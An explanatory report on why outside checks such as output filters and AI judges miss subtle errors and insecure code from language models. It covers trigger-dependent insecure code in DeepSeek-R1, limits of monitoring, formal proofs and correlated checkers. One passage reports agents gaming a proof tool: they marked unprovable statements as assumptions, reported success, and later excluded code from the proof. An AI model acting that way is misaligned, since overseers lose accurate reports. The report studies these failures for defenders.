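# Why cheap outside checks miss wrong advice and insecure code from AI models

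## Flaws that show in the text and flaws that do not

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a vast body of writing. Training a good model is so expensive that most companies selling products built on language models use a model made by someone else. They either send their users' requests to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pass on the answers, or download and run a model whose weights a developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek has published. This report calls the other party's model the *upstream model*. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in a product and is responsible for what the product does. European Union law makes a finer distinction. The list of AI Act terms from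 the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has a separate entry, "downstream provider", for a company that integrates a model into its own AI system. This report uses "deployer" for both.

Deployers often learn of a flaw they cannot fix. A deployer that rents access to a model over the internet does not have the model's weights. It can reword its own instructions to the model, report the flaw and wait. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients do not by default pass reports on to others affected by the flaw. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and how it was accessed to fix the flaw. A fix may be months away, and the deployer does not control when it arrives.

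Downloading the weights removes that obstacle, but a corrected release does not fix the copies already in use. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download and which people download more than three million times a month.

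Many of those copies have been modified anyway, because companies *fine-tune* a downloaded model, training it further on material from their own field. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) notes that they have to repeat this work for every new release of the base model, and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) adds that they may no longer have the data because of privacy rules or storage limits. Both papers propose a shortcut, which is to work out how fine-tuning changed the old weights and apply that change to the new ones. This can work well, but only if somebody has released a corrected base model.

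A deployer can repair some flaws in its own copy of a model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight models from the small Llama-3.2-1B family with the version that the developer had trained to follow instructions. On average, the eight scored 4.9 points worse at refusing harmful requests and 9.5 points worse on general knowledge and reasoning. A small patch to the weights, which needs no retraining, raised the refusal score by about 8.5 points, more than the models had lost. It barely changed the knowledge and reasoning score, so it did not restore the models' ability to answer correctly.

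Organisations also keep using models after public warnings that they are flawed. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them mentioned in the code of at least one open-source project. The database lists hidden backdoors and files that can run hostile code, not wrong answers, and a mention in code does not prove that anyone runs the model.

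The remaining option is to contain the flaw from outside. Security engineers call a safeguard placed around an unrepaired flaw a *compensating control*. The US standards agency, in NIST's *compensating controls*, reserves the term for a substitute that gives "equivalent or comparable protection". The storage industry's dictionary, in SNIA's *compensating control*, defines it more loosely as a way of mitigating a known risk where the proper technical measure may not be feasible, and lists "band-aid" as a synonym. A check around a model certainly meets the looser definition, but whether it meets NIST's depends on how many of the bad outputs it stops.

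### How an output filter works

An *output filter* is a widely used compensating control for language models. It automatically checks the model's answer before the user receives it and can block it. The filter is often a classifier, a model much smaller than the one it checks, trained on texts that people sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. It gives the finished answer a score, say between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to be unacceptable. The deployer sets a threshold beforehand. If the threshold is 0.8 and the answer scores 0.93, the user gets an apology or the answer goes to a human reviewer; if it scores 0.4, it passes. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad answers but also more good ones, such as a history lesson that quotes an insult to explain it.

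Outside checks work for slurs because nearly everything a classifier needs is in the text: the word, its common misspellings, and the neighbouring words that separate abuse from quotation. The classifier needs no facts about the user's business or health. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, and lists extra computation and vulnerability to some attacks as drawbacks. That rating applies to harmful content, which can mostly be recognised from its wording.

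A *subtle error* is a flaw that does not show in the text. The output is well formed and plausible, and recognizing that it is wrong requires knowledge of the subject or the situation.

### Three outputs that look right

In Example A, a company asks a model to write a function for its customer website that returns an invoice given its number. The model produces a few tidy lines that look up the number in the database and return the record. The code runs, and a test that requests invoice 1041 gets it. But the function never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so any customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the request can read someone else's invoice.

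The error here is a missing line, so it leaves no suspicious words for a checker to find. To catch the error, a checker would have to know that each invoice belongs to one customer, that other customers are not allowed to see it, and that no other part of the program checks the request before the function runs. The same few lines might be sound in an internal tool for the accounts department.

In Example B, a patient has failing kidneys, and a model asked how much of a drug to give states the standard adult dose. That dose is correct for most patients. But the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, and when they are failing, such a drug builds up with each dose until the standard amount is too much. To catch the error, a checker would have to know that the kidneys clear this drug, how well this patient's kidneys work, and how far to reduce the dose. The pharmacology is in a reference book,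 but the patient's kidney function is in the medical record, and the model may not have been told about it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar example, a medical answer in which a history of falls raises the risk of internal bleeding. It says even an experienced doctor needs time and close attention to evaluate such an answer.

**Example C, the misused citation.** A legal brief cites a real decision for something the court did not hold. The names, year and page number are correct, so a search in a legal database finds the decision at once. The court may have decided a narrower point, or the sentence the brief relies on may come from a dissenting judge. To catch the error, a checker would have to read the decision, work out which statements were the court's ruling, and compare the ruling with what the brief claims.

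No filter that receives only the text can always judge the invoice function or the dose correctly. It must give the same text the same score, but the same dose is right for one patient and wrong for another, so any threshold gives the wrong result for one of them. The citation is wrong for every reader, and a checker that has the decision has all the evidence it needs. For the other two, a deployer can help by supplying the patient's record or the rest of the program, but the checker then has to interpret that material, and judging the answer can be as hard as giving it.

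### A documented case: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The testers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. Before each task, they put a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They extended this sentence in 121 ways, such as by adding that the code was for a financial institution or for an industrial control system based in Tibet. None of the additions were relevant to the tasks. The testers sent each combination to the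 model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model then scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the starting rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

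The individual programs show why a deployer might miss it. Asked to process PayPal payments for an institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, handled user input unsafely and produced invalid PHP, while the accompanying text described the result as following "PayPal's best practices". Asked for something more elaborate, a website for Uyghurs, it produced a complete working application with a sign-up form, password storage and an administrator's panel. The application had no working login control, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. The problem is similar to the one in the invoice function, but on a larger scale. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe security flaws every time, whereas the same kind of site for a football fan club had milder ones.

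CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It guesses that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. DeepSeek has offered no explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, it did not respond when the *Washington Post* asked about earlier CrowdStrike findings in September 2025. The journalist Eva Fu also got no reply about the November report.

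CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each combination of words, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 in 250 at the baseline rate. Among 121 combinations, a few would differ that much from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike describes several deviations as statistically significant but does not explain how it allowed for so many comparisons. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the researcher gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication. The team ran 20 tasks five times each with two of the politically sensitive additions and a neutral control, and saw no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against the effect, because a test with 100 answers per condition would miss a real rise from 19 to 27 percent more often than not. gersonkroiz also warned that the team had no security background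 and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

In May 2026 the defence consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran a related test on newer models. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code with 130 percent more vulnerabilities when the request for an administrator's console came from a US government agency instead of a neutral user. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro wrote code with 5 percent more. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and its code had the fewest vulnerabilities of the five models tested, including the American one. The 130 percent figure calls for some caution because the comparison rests on a single task and Booz Allen argues for keeping Chinese models out of government systems. Many of the flaws got past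 standard security scanners and code review and were found only through security testing, which is more useful for a deployer to know.

On this evidence, the political effect in DeepSeek-R1 is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The evidence is firmer for the baseline rate of vulnerable code, which was roughly one program in five without any trigger.

Companies that deploy such a model can take some precautions without repairing it. CrowdStrike advises them to test it thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks are not enough. Booz Allen says corporate buyers normally run each prompt only once, although the model's behaviour varies from run to run. It repeated its own key tests up to 15 times. Companies can also leave their name and location out of the instructions, as the tasks never needed them. That would not have helped with the Uyghur website, where the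 subject was part of the task. A list of forbidden words would also help little, because it covers only the triggers that somebody has already found, and CrowdStrike looked for political ones because they were easy to anticipate.

### Measuring a checker

CrowdStrike's scoring model was itself a *checker*, which is any rule, program, person or other model that accepts or rejects a model's output. Four quantities describe how well a checker performs.

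*Recall* is the share of flawed outputs that the checker flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. A checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so neither figure means much without the other. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are flawed, which is how often a warning is worth a reviewer's time. The *residual error rate* is the share of flawed outputs among those the checker lets through. It measures the errors that reach the user, and it depends on the upstream model as well as the checker, because the same filter leaves more errors behind when the model makes more of them.

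Published figures often combine these quantities. To test its scoring model, CrowdStrike had a person score 85 of the answers, and it reports 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89, which combines precision and recall. Both figures are respectable, but neither gives the share of vulnerable programs that the scoring model would have passed as safe.

All four quantities also depend on someone having established which outputs are flawed. Ordinary readers can do that for slurs, but it is much less settled for code. In the failed replication, which used different tasks and a different scoring prompt, the automatic judge rated 85 percent of DeepSeek-R1's programs vulnerable even without political words in the request. gersonkroiz suspected that the tasks were too hard or the prompt was badly written, and admitted to being unsure what makes code "vulnerable". A commenter who read the programs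 concluded that the ratings were correct.

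## Why judging an answer can be as hard as giving it

For many questions, a deployer that cannot fix its upstream model has no checker available that costs much less than the model and makes fewer mistakes. If such a checker existed, the deployer could use it to answer the questions directly and would not need the model.

### Turning a checker into an answerer

Suppose a hospital buys a checker that accepts or rejects proposed answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the standard dose of a drug is safe for a particular patient. Its recall is 95 percent and its false alarm rate is 5 percent, so it rejects 95 of every 100 wrong answers and accepts 95 of every 100 right ones. The hospital can now answer the dose question without a language model. It submits "yes" as the proposed answer, then answers "yes" if the checker accepts and "no" if the checker rejects.

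Suppose the dose is safe for 700 of 1,000 patients and unsafe for the other 300. The checker accepts the answer "yes" for 665 of the 700 and rejects it for 285 of the 300, so the hospital gets the right answer for 950 patients. The checker is 95 percent accurate on both groups, so its overall accuracy would be the same for any mix of patients. If the upstream model is right only 90 percent of the time and costs more to run, the hospital should use the checker instead.

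Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*. It also works in reverse: if nobody has built a low-compute program that answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question well, nobody has a low-compute checker that judges the answers well either.

The argument needs both rates, because a checker that accepts everything gives the right verdict on 90 percent of the answers from a model that is right 90 percent of the time, yet catches no errors. The hospital's procedure would turn that checker into a program that always answers "yes". The argument also applies only to checkers that are accurate on all kinds of questions. If a model regularly overlooks kidney disease, a rule that flags every dose of a kidney-cleared drug when the conversation contains no kidney test is useful and easy to run, even though it can't answer any dosing questions itself. A checker that is less accurate than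 the model can also catch some of its errors if the two go wrong on different questions.

With more than two possible answers, the hospital has to offer them to the checker one at a time and pick among those it accepts. Each wrong option has a 5 percent chance of being accepted. If these errors are independent and the hospital picks at random among the accepted options, it gets the right answer about 86 percent of the time with five options, 61 percent with twenty and 2 percent with a thousand. Even a ten-line program has far more than a thousand possible versions. So a good checker of code does not give the deployer an easy way to write code, and reviewing a program may well be easier than writing it, though only measurement can show by how much.

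The conclusion is also less striking if the checker has information that the model does not have. A one-line rule that uses the patient's kidney function from the medical record can beat a far larger model that lacks the record. The deployer should then ask why the model does not get the record too. Privacy rules may be the reason, if they keep the record inside the hospital while the model runs elsewhere. Other information, such as the result of running a program the model has just written, does not exist until the model has answered.

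Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, note that if a safety filter is as powerful as the model it checks, it is unclear how to make the filter trustworthy, or why anyone would still use the model. They also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that there can be models whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem concerns a model built to deceive, so it does not apply to mistakes that nobody has tried to hide.

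### Missing facts and undecidable behaviour

Making a checker larger or more capable does not help when the deciding fact is missing from its input, as the patient's kidney function is in Example B. A filter that receives only the sentence with the standard dose can pass it every time, block it every time or block it at random. In each case its recall equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

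Checking code has a mathematical limit, even when the deployer can give the checker the whole program. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. According to Rice's theorem, for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always give the correct yes or no in finite time. Whether a program ever returns another customer's invoice is one such property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which a simple search can check.

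The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P in isolation and, if P stops, hands out a stranger's invoice. The new program leaks an invoice exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of invoice leaks would reveal whether P stops. Since this would work for every P, Turing's result means that no such detector can exist.

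Rice's theorem proves less than people sometimes claim. It rules out a tool that is right about every program. It does not rule out a tool that is right about 99 percent of the programs people actually write, one that catches every flaw but raises false alarms, or one that sometimes answers "don't know". Static analysers, which search code for known weaknesses without running it, make compromises like these. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. If a program has only finitely many possible states, a tool can in principle check them all, though there are usually far too many. A deployer can also refuse any program that comes without a proof that it behaves well.

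Tools miss the flaw in Example A because they lack the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Rice's theorem does not explain the miss, because the invoice function is a few lines long and always stops, so a tool could work out exactly what the function does.

### When nobody knows the right output

Software testers met this difficulty long before language models existed. To test a program, a tester needs to know what it should output, and testers call the source of that knowledge an *oracle*. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no oracle, or none that a tester could consult with a reasonable amount of work. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has, and others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also included programs whose testers have a mistaken oracle because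 they misunderstood what the program should do.

The same problems apply to language models. Most people who ask a model for a dose ask because they do not know it. Models write code faster than reviewers can read it. A manager who has never thought about customers changing the number in a request will test the invoice function by asking for invoice 1041, receive it, and approve the function.

Weyuker's remedies are modest. A tester can run the program on simple inputs and work out the answers by hand. The tester can often also tell that a result, such as a negative dose, is wrong without knowing the right one. A more expensive option is to have a second team write the same program independently and compare the outputs. Weyuker called this second program a pseudo-oracle. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong, but they may also agree because both contain the same mistake.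 For example, two teams that didn't know about invoice ownership would both leave it out.

### Where checking is cheap

Sometimes another person has already done the work and written it down. A checker with no legal or medical expertise can then use a database to find out whether a court decision exists or whether a drug comes in 50-milligram tablets. But a lookup settles only what the record contains. In Example C, it would confirm only that the decision exists.

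Other answers are hard to find but easy to test. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 24 attempts, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the gap is so large that widely used encryption relies on it. The reduction doesn't apply here, because there are far too many candidates to give the checker one by one.

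Often only one of two opposite claims is easy to test. A single request for invoice 1042 by a customer who doesn't own it can show that the invoice function leaks. To show that it never leaks, a tester would have to try every customer with every invoice, or find an argument that covers every case. A reported security hole is therefore much easier to confirm than a claim that the code has none.

Freivalds' test checks whether two matrices, which are tables of numbers, have been multiplied correctly. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in 1977, and its reliability and the amount of computation it needs are known exactly. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes n × n × n multiplications, because the result has n × n entries and each requires n multiplications. In theory, the number of steps in the fastest known methods grows roughly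 as n to the power 2.37. Suppose a program is given matrices A and B and returns a matrix C as their product. Recomputing the product would check C, but would mean doing the whole multiplication again.

Freivalds' test checks whether C is the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. It uses a list r of n zeros and ones, each chosen by a coin toss. The test multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists are the same, so any difference means C is wrong.

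A small case shows how an error can escape. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the program returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four possible lists r:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | no |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | yes |
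| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | yes |

Half of the lists expose this error, and at least half would expose any other error in a table of any size. Alexandrova and Lei (2013) prove this in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington. Let D be the true product minus the claimed product C. If C is wrong, D contains at least one nonzero number d, in some row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times the random list r is zero in every row, including row i. The total for that row is d times the jth entry of r, plus a sum that depends only on the other entries. Once the coins for the other entries have been flipped, at most one value of the jth entry can make the total zero, and the last coin produces that value with a probability of at most one half.

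Each round takes three multiplications of a table by a list, or about 3 × n × n steps. For n = 1,000 that is 3 million steps, compared with a billion for the school method. Because the rounds are independent, the chance that k rounds all miss an error is at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty rounds take 60 million steps, and the chance that they miss a wrong table is less than one in a million. The test never rejects a correct product. The coin flips that determine r must happen after the program has given its answer, since anyone who knew r beforehand could construct a wrong table that passes.

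*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned this kind of test into a general method called program checking. A checker judges a program's output on one input, and may run the program again on other inputs to do so, as Mori and Itoh explain in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. It does not establish that the program is right on every input. If the program is correct, the checker must accept with high probability, and if the output is wrong, it must reject with high probability. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be fast. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) gives the reason for a rule of this kind, which is that a checker that runs faster than any correct solution cannot work by solving the problem itself.

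One of Blum and Kannan's checkers is for programs that decide whether two networks of points and lines, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers that they are the same, the checker can use it to find the matching labels point by point, and then compare the lines. If the program answers that they differ, there is no match to inspect. The checker therefore picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to see whether it reports that the shuffled network matches G. When G and H differ, a correct program's answers always identify the network that was picked. When they are the same, their shuffled copies look alike, so the program can only guess which one was picked. Its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million.

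This works because the checker can make up new questions whose answers it already knows. Nobody knows how to alter a patient's case so that the right dose is certain in advance, and the same is true of most questions people ask a language model.

Ergün and colleagues made checking even faster by accepting less certainty. Suppose that a program returns a million numbers, supposedly in order. Reading them all takes a million steps. Comparing random neighbours is quicker but unreliable. If the program has put the larger half of the numbers before the smaller half, only one of the 999,999 neighbouring pairs is out of order. One of their tests picks the number at a random position and searches for it as if the list were sorted, by looking at the middle number, discarding the half that should not contain the target and repeating. That takes about 20 steps. The search always succeeds in a sorted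 list, and it fails about half of the time in the list with the swapped halves. Another test picks random numbers from the input and searches for them in the output, because the program might have returned a sorted list of the wrong numbers. Together the tests reliably catch output that is far from correct, but they usually miss a single misplaced number. That may be acceptable for sorting, but the whole flaw in Example A is one missing check.

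### Answers that carry a proof

Freivalds' test needs only the answer. For other problems, whoever produces the answer can supply extra evidence, called a *certificate*, that makes the answer quick to check. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what the program may do. The producer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself which statement needs proving, confirms that the proof proves it, and then runs the program without further monitoring.

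It makes no difference who wrote the program or why. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the proof fails or the altered program is still safe. The recipient has to trust only its own policy and a small, simple proof validator. In Necula's examples, the policy covered things like which parts of the computer's memory a program may read, so a program could obey it and still add up the wrong numbers.

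Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs, also separates writing a proof from checking it. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against fixed rules, so the proof can come from any source. The main obstacle used to be the work of writing the proofs, but AI models now write long proofs that Lean accepts.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could take a *specification*, a formal description of what a program must do, and write both the program and a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. Models available in September 2025 succeeded on 82.2 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs; 44.2 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 26.8 percent in Lean. On the narrower task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best score had risen from 68 to 89 percent since June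 2024.

A year later, the method had moved from exercises to working software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write encryption and secure-messaging software in SPARK, a language for systems that must not fail. An agent wrote code, a proof tool listed the statements it could not prove, and the agent revised the code until none were left. The tool eventually proved 49,280 statements about nearly 78,000 lines of code, almost all of it written by the agents. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of human supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer, although Philipp calls this single comparison only illustrative. For most modules, the proofs rule out certain failures while the program runs, such as reading outside the memory it may use. They establish that the result is correct only for some of the simpler components.

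The agents also tried to get round the proof tool. When one of them could not prove certain statements, it marked them as assumptions, which the tool accepts without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed this. After Philipp forbade it, the agent excluded many pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. Lean has a comparable loophole, a placeholder for a missing proof. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) rejects any proof that contains this placeholder, which a program can check for.

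A deployer that accepts proofs in place of reviews still trusts the compiler that translates the code for the machine, any code the proof doesn't cover, and everything the specification leaves out. For example, an encryption program can return correct results and still reveal a secret key through the time it takes to run. Philipp used separate measuring tools to check for such leaks.

### Proving the wrong thing

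With a poor specification, a prover would accept Example A. A natural specification for the invoice function requires it, for every number n, to return the database record under n, or "not found" if there is none. The function does that. The proof would cover invoices 1041 and 1042, but any customer could still read both.

A better specification requires that, for every customer c and every number n, the function returns the record under n if it exists and belongs to c, and otherwise returns "not found". The original function fails this specification, and a prover could use any invoice that belongs to another customer as a counterexample. But the original function does not take the customer as an input. Somebody had to notice that it matters who is asking before anyone could write the better specification.

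*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an even shorter example. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set contains 182 Dafny cases in which the specification does not match the plain-English request, and Dafny accepts the proofs in all of them.

Philipp's project produced real errors of this kind. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and an agent swapped two of them. Every proof passed because no specification covered the order. The opening exchange with another computer also appeared to work, and the error showed up only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent program for the same protocol. In another module, a routine always packed two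 bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed this error.

Ma and colleagues measured how often a model leaves something out of a specification. They took 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and built a formal specification and a proven fix for each. One issue was a chart whose axis cut off part of the data. Its specification requires that the frame contain every point and that each side of the frame touch a point. Without the second requirement, a frame much too large for the data would pass.

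The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.8 without giving it a specification. Its fixes passed the projects' hidden tests for 85.0 percent of the issues. AI auditors searched for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the programmers' own, and found some for 26.8 percent of all issues. That left 58.2 percent where the fix passed the tests and the auditors found no difference. The 26.8 percent figure may overstate the number of real mistakes, because a bug report seldom settles what should happen on every input, and two fixes can reasonably differ. Still, the result is a reason not to treat passed tests as proof that a fix is correct.

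When the model received a correct specification, its success rate on the hidden tests rose to about 95 percent, and nearly all of those fixes also came with a valid proof. A deployer cannot count on that improvement, because the system that wrote the specifications had seen the correct fix. When Claude had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, between 83.8 and 85.6 percent of its fixes passed the tests, depending on the proof language, which is no better than when it worked without a specification. It could write the proofs, but only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed were right about some of the functions involved but did not constrain the others at all. The auditors were also language models, so the 56 percent is an estimate.

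In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the specification had to require that two numbers share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, which allows pairs such as 3 and 6. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that missing constraints were the most common semantic error in specifications written by Claude. The reference specifications also had errors, so people should read an existing specification before relying on it.

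Another model can help compare the specification with the request. Amster and colleagues found that a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever specification comes next as sorting. Their tool therefore has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list without its last element, and the second model flagged the difference. On the Dafny cases, the tool caught 94.5 percent of the faulty specifications and raised false alarms on about 8 percent of the sound ones, compared with 20 percent for a single model that read both texts. These were short textbook programs with planted errors, so the tool may do worse on real projects.

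Such a tool can only find differences between the specification and what somebody asked for. In Example A, the company asked for a function that returns an invoice given its number, and the inadequate specification matches that request. The missing rule has to come from someone who knows the business, or from a document where they wrote it down.

Formal proof still makes judging easier, because a specification is often much shorter than the program and the deployer can reuse it. Once a company has formally specified that no customer may read another customer's invoices, it can require a proof that every later version of the code obeys that rule, whichever model wrote it. Necula had the recipient of the code write the policy, and there is good reason to keep that arrangement with AI models. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same wrong assumption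 into both, and this can also happen if the agent writes the specification.

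## What an imperfect checker changes, in numbers

Most language model answers come without a proof, so a deployer usually has to rely on a checker that makes mistakes. The checker's results depend on three rates: the share p of the model's answers that are wrong, the checker's recall r, and its false alarm rate f.

The checker misses a share 1 − r of the wrong answers, so wrong answers that pass make up p(1 − r) of all answers. Sound answers that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the residual error rate:

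residual error rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Precision comes from the flagged answers in the same way. Wrong answers that the checker flags make up pr of the total, and sound ones make up (1 − p)f:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 50 are wrong. A checker judges 80 percent of them correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers (r = 0.8) and 190 of the 950 sound ones (f = 0.2). It passes the other 770, of which 10 are wrong. The error rate among the answers that pass is 1.3 percent, down from 5 percent before checking, but about five in six flags are false alarms.

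If the deployer used this checker to answer the questions directly, it would get 200 of them wrong, compared with the model's 50. It still removes four in five of the model's errors, because it is usually right on the questions the model gets wrong.

In this example, there is 1 wrong answer for every 19 sound ones before the check. The checker passes 20 percent of the wrong answers and 80 percent of the sound ones, which cuts the ratio of wrong to sound answers from 1:19 to 1:76. In general, a check multiplies this ratio by (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is recall (the share of wrong answers it flags) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of sound answers it flags). It therefore helps whenever recall is higher than the false alarm rate, but it removes all errors only if recall is 100 percent. Real recall may be well below 80 percent. For example, standard code scanners missed many of the flaws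 in Booz Allen's tests.

Now suppose the checker shares some of the model's mistakes and catches only 20 of the 50 wrong answers. It passes 790 answers, of which 30 are wrong, so the residual error rate is 3.8 percent. Its recall has halved, but its overall accuracy has only fallen from 80 to 78 percent because most of the answers it judges are correct. A deployer who knew only the accuracy would not notice the drop in recall.

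### Stacking checkers

A second checker that fails independently of the first divides the ratio of wrong to sound answers by four again. Only 2 of the 50 wrong answers get past both checkers, along with 608 sound ones, so the residual error rate is 0.3 percent. However, the pair blocks 39 percent of all answers. If the second checker instead misses the same 10 wrong answers as the first and adds its own false alarms, it removes only sound answers, and the residual error rate rises from 1.3 to 1.6 percent.

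Most pairs of checkers make partly correlated errors. If two checkers each err with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ for three leading models from different companies as they picked the better of two responses. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table includes two checkers with that correlation for both missed errors and false alarms.

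| Checkers | Wrong answers passed | Sound answers passed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| One, independent of the model | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| One that shares the model's mistakes | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |
| Two, independent of each other | 2 | 608 | 0.3% |
| Two, with correlation 0.56 | 6.5 | 693 | 0.9% |
| Two that miss the same errors | 10 | 608 | 1.6% |

Correlated errors also limit how much a larger panel helps. A formula from survey statistics treats n correlated votes as equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is their average correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on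 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people about what a sentence implies. The people often disagreed among themselves, so some of these shared errors may be debatable.

The formula does not predict whether a panel will beat its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel still beat each of them.

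Weighting checkers by their reliability can work much better than treating them equally. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 weak checkers to pick one of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. Their method estimates each checker's reliability mainly from its agreement with the others, and needs correct labels for only about 1 percent of the questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen answer was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.4 percent for the model's first answer and 69.1 percent for the answer with the highest unweighted average score from ten of the checkers. Adding more checkers brought smaller and smaller gains, because the checkers shared biases on hard questions.

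These gains do not carry over to every task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reused scores released by the same project. Picking the answer with the highest combined score was 86 to 93 percent accurate on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but only about 43 percent accurate on the science benchmark GPQA, where a single verdict from one AI judge was more accurate.

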